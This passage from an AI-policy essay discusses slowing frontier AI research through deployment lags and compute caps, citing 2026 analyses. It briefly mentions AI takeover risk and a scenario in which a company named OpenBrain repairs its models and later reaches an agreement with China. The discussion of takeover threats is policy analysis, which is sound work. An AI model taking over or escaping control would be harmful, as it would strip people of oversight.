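Another way to slow research is a deployment lag, a longer version of the waiting period that Amodei proposes. Under a six-month lag, a company could use only models at least six months old to do AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean (2026) recommend combining a lag with a limit on computing power for AI research if politics allows, because the limit works immediately and the lag has more benefits in the long run. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026)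 add that rules for American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less to copy or steal.

Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use it mainly to set up something longer-lasting, such as the international agreement in AI 2040. OpenBrain spends its few extra months on the technical repair, but reaches an agreement with China only after building Safer-4.
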